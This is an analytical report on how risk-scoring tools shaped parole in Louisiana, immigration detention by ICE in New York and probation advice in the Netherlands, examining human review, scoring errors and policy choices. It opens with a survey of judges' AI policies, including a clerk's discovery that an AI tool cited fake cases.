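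Its evidence about supervision may matter more for defendants. About 20% of judges formally prohibit their chambers staff from using AI, 33% permit it, and 24% have no official policy. Some judges did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write a memo she had already written, and found that ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. A clerk who used the tool instead of writing the memo might not have noticed the fake cases, and the judge and the defendant might not have learned that AI was involved.

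## Cases in which a score settled the matter

Since August 2024, Louisiana has barred prisoners from parole, without any human check, if a state program rates them a moderate or high risk. They cannot ask the parole board for release, and the board cannot choose to hear them anyway. Immigration officers in New York and probation workers in the Netherlands were allowed to disagree with their tools, but their involvement gave people little protection.

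### Louisiana's parole score

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of an effort to reduce the prison population. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that prisons would flood the riskiest people with services such as addiction counselling and job training. A high score was therefore meant to get a prisoner more help.

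But TIGER influenced parole before 2024. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), prisons had used the scores since 2018, partly to guide parole decisions, and law students cited good scores when they argued for their clients' release. One low-risk prisoner, Theortric Givens, was released after 44 years partly because of his score. It is therefore only partly true that Louisiana turned a treatment tool into a parole tool in 2024. The board could already consider the score, but that year it became a condition of parole that the board could not waive.

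Louisiana's legislature abolished parole for nearly all new prisoners from 1 August 2024. Among people already in prison, only those rated low risk can still apply. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica, which investigated the law with the newsroom Verite News, that no other state uses scores to exclude so many prisoners automatically. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, were rated moderate or high risk, though some of them were ineligible for parole anyway. By 13 December, at least 70 hearings had been cancelled because of the scores.

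Calvin Alexander was due to have one of those hearings. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before the hearing, he learned by letter that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk.

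Most of the factors TIGER counts are from a prisoner's past, such as his crimes, his age at first arrest, his work history and any earlier revocation of parole. After a 1994 drug conviction, Alexander had violated parole by drinking and staying out past curfew. Nothing he did in prison could make up for this. "There is nothing I can do to change it," he told the reporters about his score.

Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record, including two revocations of parole, when he went before the board in 2021. His prison's warden praised his work on his addictions and noted that he kept taking classes after they stopped earning him time off his sentence. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and Allen said he thought it was. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, working full time as a truck driver, and had not violated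 his parole.

Allen's success does not prove that his TIGER rating was wrong, because many people with a moderate rating never reoffend. Suppose 40 of every 100 people with a certain score would reoffend. If a board cannot tell which 40, hearing all 100 cases will not make its decisions more accurate. But if wardens' evidence lets the board pick out 30 people of whom only six would reoffend, the hearings free 24 people who would not reoffend. Louisiana's law prevents the board from holding hearings to identify these lower-risk people.

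Even before the law required it, some board members refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score, much as Isaac Taylor's Judge Joe always follows his program. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board until 2024, says he would not reject someone just for being a moderate risk. A prisoner's prospects could therefore depend on which members heard his case. The law removed that element of luck by requiring all members to follow the stricter practice.

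LSU claims that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. About 42% of people returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been 58% accurate. If all these figures measure the same outcome, the old tool was only slightly better than that guess, and TIGER is a real improvement. But the claim comes from the university that built TIGER, and an overall accuracy rate cannot be used to work out how many of the 13,000 would stay out of trouble.

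### How much of the fall in paroles TIGER explains

ProPublica later compared the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 with his first two years. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the number of prisoners paroled fell from 858 to 185.

TIGER prevents hearings, so it can explain only the part of the fall in paroles that comes from holding fewer of them. The board also released a smaller share of the people it heard, 26% instead of 48%. At the old rate, 714 hearings would have freed about 343 people, so the drop in hearings would account for 515 of the 673 lost paroles. At the new rate, 1,785 hearings would have freed about 463 people, so the drop would account for about 278.

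Even the smaller number is not all due to TIGER. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one, and a temporary surge in eligible prisoners from a 2017 law was already ending. The cancelled hearings are firmer evidence of TIGER's effect. At the old rate, 70 hearings would have led to about 34 releases, and probably fewer for people with higher scores. But that count leaves out everyone who never got a hearing date.

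The lower release rate must have other causes, because removing the riskier prisoners should leave a group that the board is more willing to release. The law now requires every panel to be unanimous. If each of three members independently votes for release 60% of the time, a majority favours release in 65% of cases, but all three agree to it in only 22%. Landry has also appointed five of the seven members. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says that violent and sex offenders make up a larger share of the remaining prisoners.

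Patrick McMath, the senator who wrote the bill, said it would make the system more efficient. He argued that the board was getting so many unrealistic petitions that the most deserving prisoners did not get priority. ProPublica replies that the number of cases the board heard fell by 40% between 2016 and 2023. A board that hears fewer cases can still have a long queue, so this does not quite refute him. But his argument supports hearing low-risk prisoners first, not permanently denying the others a hearing.

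The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, defended the reforms by saying they would "enhance public safety". The corrections department's figures seem to contradict her, since 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2% of parolees. But boards choose safer prisoners, which could account for most of that gap even if parole did nothing. A stronger objection is that the law often only delays release. Alexander's sentence ends in about five years, so keeping him in prison protects the public from him only until he is about 75.

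### A tool that could not recommend release

In New York, an officer formally decided every case. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests people for deportation, can detain or release many of them while they await an immigration court hearing. Since about 2013, its officers have consulted a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. According to the Bronx Times, it considers factors such as family and community ties.

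In June 2017, ICE altered the program so that it could no longer recommend release. Belsher, Hodgson and colleagues represented detainees in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action against ICE's New York office. Their *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020) describes a second change. Under the old rules, the program gave 14 points to people who had entered the country unlawfully after 2014, none to those who had entered earlier, and one if the date was unknown. After the change, it appears to have given all of them 14 points. Since ten points meant high risk, a man who had crossed the border in 1995 and stayed out of trouble since could go from zero points to high risk.

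This is one side's account, but it relies on a scoring table that ICE itself produced. ICE also told its offices by email that all recommendations would now be "compliant" with President Trump's executive orders on immigration. Evans and Koulish (2020), who say they were the first to obtain the algorithm, similarly conclude in *Manipulating Risk* that it linked detention to enforcement policy rather than risk.

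The New York office almost stopped releasing people. Newsday reports these figures from a later ruling by the judge, Alvin Hellerstein:

| Period | Released | Bond set |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

ICE denied having a no-release policy. It said that officers still reviewed each case and that the figures reflected the mix of cases and supervisors' discretion, according to Midpage's (2020) summary of the court's opinion. A different mix of cases could explain some decline, but hardly such a sudden and nearly complete one. In March 2020 Hellerstein ordered ICE not to apply any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017.

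ICE asked the judge to forbid it only from denying release "without making individualized determinations". He called that wording "useless", and the office's conduct suggests the reason was that an officer can fill in a separate form for every person and still detain them all. ICE had introduced a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons, but one of its officials testified that the office had changed nothing else. Officers still considered the altered tool's recommendation, and nobody was assigned to review the worksheets.

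The tool was probably not the main cause of the detentions. New policy directives discouraged release at about the same time, and because the tool could never recommend release, its recommendations gave officers little information about the person being assessed. The tool may still have made detention easier. Lenient recommendations in Kentucky seem to have shielded judges from blame for releasing people, whereas any ICE officer who released someone would have done so without the tool's support.

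A 2022 settlement required officers to consider release in every covered case, document their assessments and undergo training. But the detainees' lawyers said in a filing, summarised in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), that the office released one person and offered bond to none between January 2024 and February 2025. Judge Hellerstein later ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. He ordered a compliance plan and extended monitoring by one day for each day that ICE failed to comply, according to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. The training and paperwork had changed very little for officers whose agency did not want people released.

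### Swapped formulas in the Netherlands

Dutch probation workers advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders. For each report they must use OxRec, a formula developed at Oxford University that uses 13 facts, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance of reoffending within two years. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

The Dutch justice inspectorate found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) that the probation service had used OxRec incorrectly since adopting it in 2018. The software applied the formula for prisoners to people not in prison, and vice versa, so it underestimated prisoners' risk and overestimated everyone else's. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

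Other problems came from how the service had adapted the tool. The weights were based on data from Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, although many of the Dutch people it scored had never been in prison. The service also scored everyone as if they had no severe mental illness. In a Dutch validation study the AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden.

The inspectors estimated the effect of these flaws by running every possible combination of answers through the correct and incorrect versions. The flaws changed the risk category in 21% of combinations for reoffending in general and 6% for violent reoffending. About two-thirds of the wrong categories for general reoffending were too low. The simulation counted every combination equally, no matter how many people in the Netherlands it describes, so the share of real reports with a wrong category could be well above or below 21%. Inspectie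 Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), refers to approximately a quarter of *recommendations*, which the simulation cannot support.

Dutch probation workers did not catch the fault in seven years, whereas child-welfare workers in Allegheny County often resisted miscalculated scores. The Dutch workers had much less chance of noticing. When the program gave a man a 34% chance of reoffending instead of 39%, they could not tell from his file that the number was wrong, and both figures counted as medium risk. They could not see the formula's weights in their software, and they often did not learn whether someone had reoffended.

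The service also encouraged them to trust the tool, telling them in a training podcast that their own judgment was only as reliable as tossing a coin. The software displayed OxRec's result and then immediately prompted the worker for a final judgment, which matched the result in 78% of cases. As in Dane County, much of that agreement might have occurred without the tool. The inspectors interviewed only five workers. Some said OxRec could sway their judgment in a doubtful case, while others said they could certainly depart from its result.

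A simple software test could have found the mistake, which more careful workers would probably have missed. The formula is public, so a programmer could have calculated one prisoner's score by hand and compared it with the program's.

The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. It plans to use the tool again after further improvements, and until then relies on measures such as colleagues checking each other's advice. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the responsible minister regretted the wrong categories. But he wrote that it was impossible to establish whether they had changed any advice or sentence, because the advice always involved a human judgment that nobody could reconstruct.

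Keeping a person involved can make the effects of a scoring mistake harder to trace. The Dutch service can recalculate its scores, but it cannot find out what its workers would have advised if they had seen the correct ones. If Louisiana found a similar mistake in TIGER, it could run the correct formula on its records and list every prisoner whom the mistake had barred.

### Who could have changed the result

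Meaningful review requires authority, information, time and incentive, and the three systems lacked different parts of this:

| | Louisiana parole | New York immigration detention | Dutch probation advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could depart from the tool** | nobody on the parole board | the officer, and in some cases an immigration judge later | the probation worker, then the prosecutor or judge |
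| **With what information** | none, because there is no hearing | the person's record and ties, and a tool that never favoured release | interviews and records, and a score without its weights |
| **With how much time** | none | no reliable figure | time for interviews, but the final judgment came straight after the score |
| **With what incentive** | none | directives discouraged release, and nobody reviewed the worksheets | workers had to justify disagreeing, and their training praised the tool |

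Restoring the Louisiana board's power to hear moderate-risk prisoners would give people like Alexander a chance, though perhaps a small one with the current members. The New York officers already had the power to release people and rarely used it. A warning like the one *Loomis* requires would have done little in New York, and it would not have helped Dutch workers find a fault that nobody knew about.

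### Faults of the software and faults of the policy

One way to separate the faults of automation from those of the policy behind it is to ask whether the same people would suffer if clerks applied the same rule with pencil and paper. If they would, the computer is not the main problem.

Clerks who calculated TIGER's formula by hand would also have barred Alexander. Legislators chose to make parole depend on the score, and they set the limit at low risk. They could have kept TIGER and let moderate-risk prisoners apply after several years of good conduct. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, also suspects that the law breaks the constitutional ban on increasing a sentence retroactively, since the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. Her objection would apply equally if the state had retroactively denied parole to everyone convicted of certain crimes,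 without using a score.

The choice of inputs is harder to classify. The economist Megan Stevenson objects that TIGER counts a prisoner's work history, which in effect makes poor people less eligible for parole than wealthier ones. But work history is a reasonable input for a tool that decides who needs job training. The unfairness comes from using it to determine parole eligibility, so someone who checked only the software could miss it.

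OxRec has a similar problem with its use of income and a score for the defendant's neighbourhood. The inspectorate concluded that both probably discriminate indirectly by race or nationality. Dutch law allows this only under strict conditions, which the probation service had not met. One condition is that the inputs substantially improve the forecast. The service had defended the neighbourhood score by pointing out that it barely changes the result, but under this condition that is a reason to remove it.

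ICE could have adopted its policy without a computer by telling officers to release almost nobody. Using software let the change spread more easily and made it harder to notice. According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, one update altered the recommendations in every office, and the detainees' lawyers obtained the New York figures only after suing for them.

The swapped Dutch formulas are the clearest example of a fault caused by automation. Clerks make arithmetic mistakes too, but hundreds of them would be unlikely to make the same one for seven years unless someone had given them mislabeled formulas. Correcting the software removes the fault, so the fault is a difficulty-based reason for checking. A more accurate TIGER would not answer Alexander's complaint in the same way, because he wanted someone to consider what he had done since his conviction. His complaint is closer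 to the argument that a court owes each person individual judgment.

### How often such failures happen

These three cases became public because something had gone wrong, so nobody can use them to estimate how often such failures occur. Alexander could complain about a cancelled hearing, and the New York detainees had lawyers who could sue for records. People have no reason to report a mistake that helps them, which matters in the Netherlands, where the simulation suggests that most of the wrong categories were too low.

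LSU chose to publicise Givens, whose low score helped him get out of prison, just as reporters chose to write about Alexander. Neither case shows how many prisoners TIGER has helped or harmed.

The Dutch inspection comes closest to a systematic check. In its first investigation of algorithms, the inspectorate examined the software of four risk tools and found coding mistakes only in OxRec. It chose the four because they were important and the possible harm was serious, rather than at random. Even in a random sample, one faulty tool in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%.

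The answer would also depend on which tools count. The probation service said OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning, while the inspectorate considers it a high-risk AI system that must meet most of the EU's requirements from August 2030. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues use OxRec to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. The inspectorate does not count the other three tools as AI, because people devised their rules. An audit limited to AI would skip them, although a mistake in one of them could affect a sentence just as easily. For a better estimate, inspectors would need to draw a random sample of all the scoring tools that courts, prisons and probation services use, read the code, and trace what happened to the people scored.
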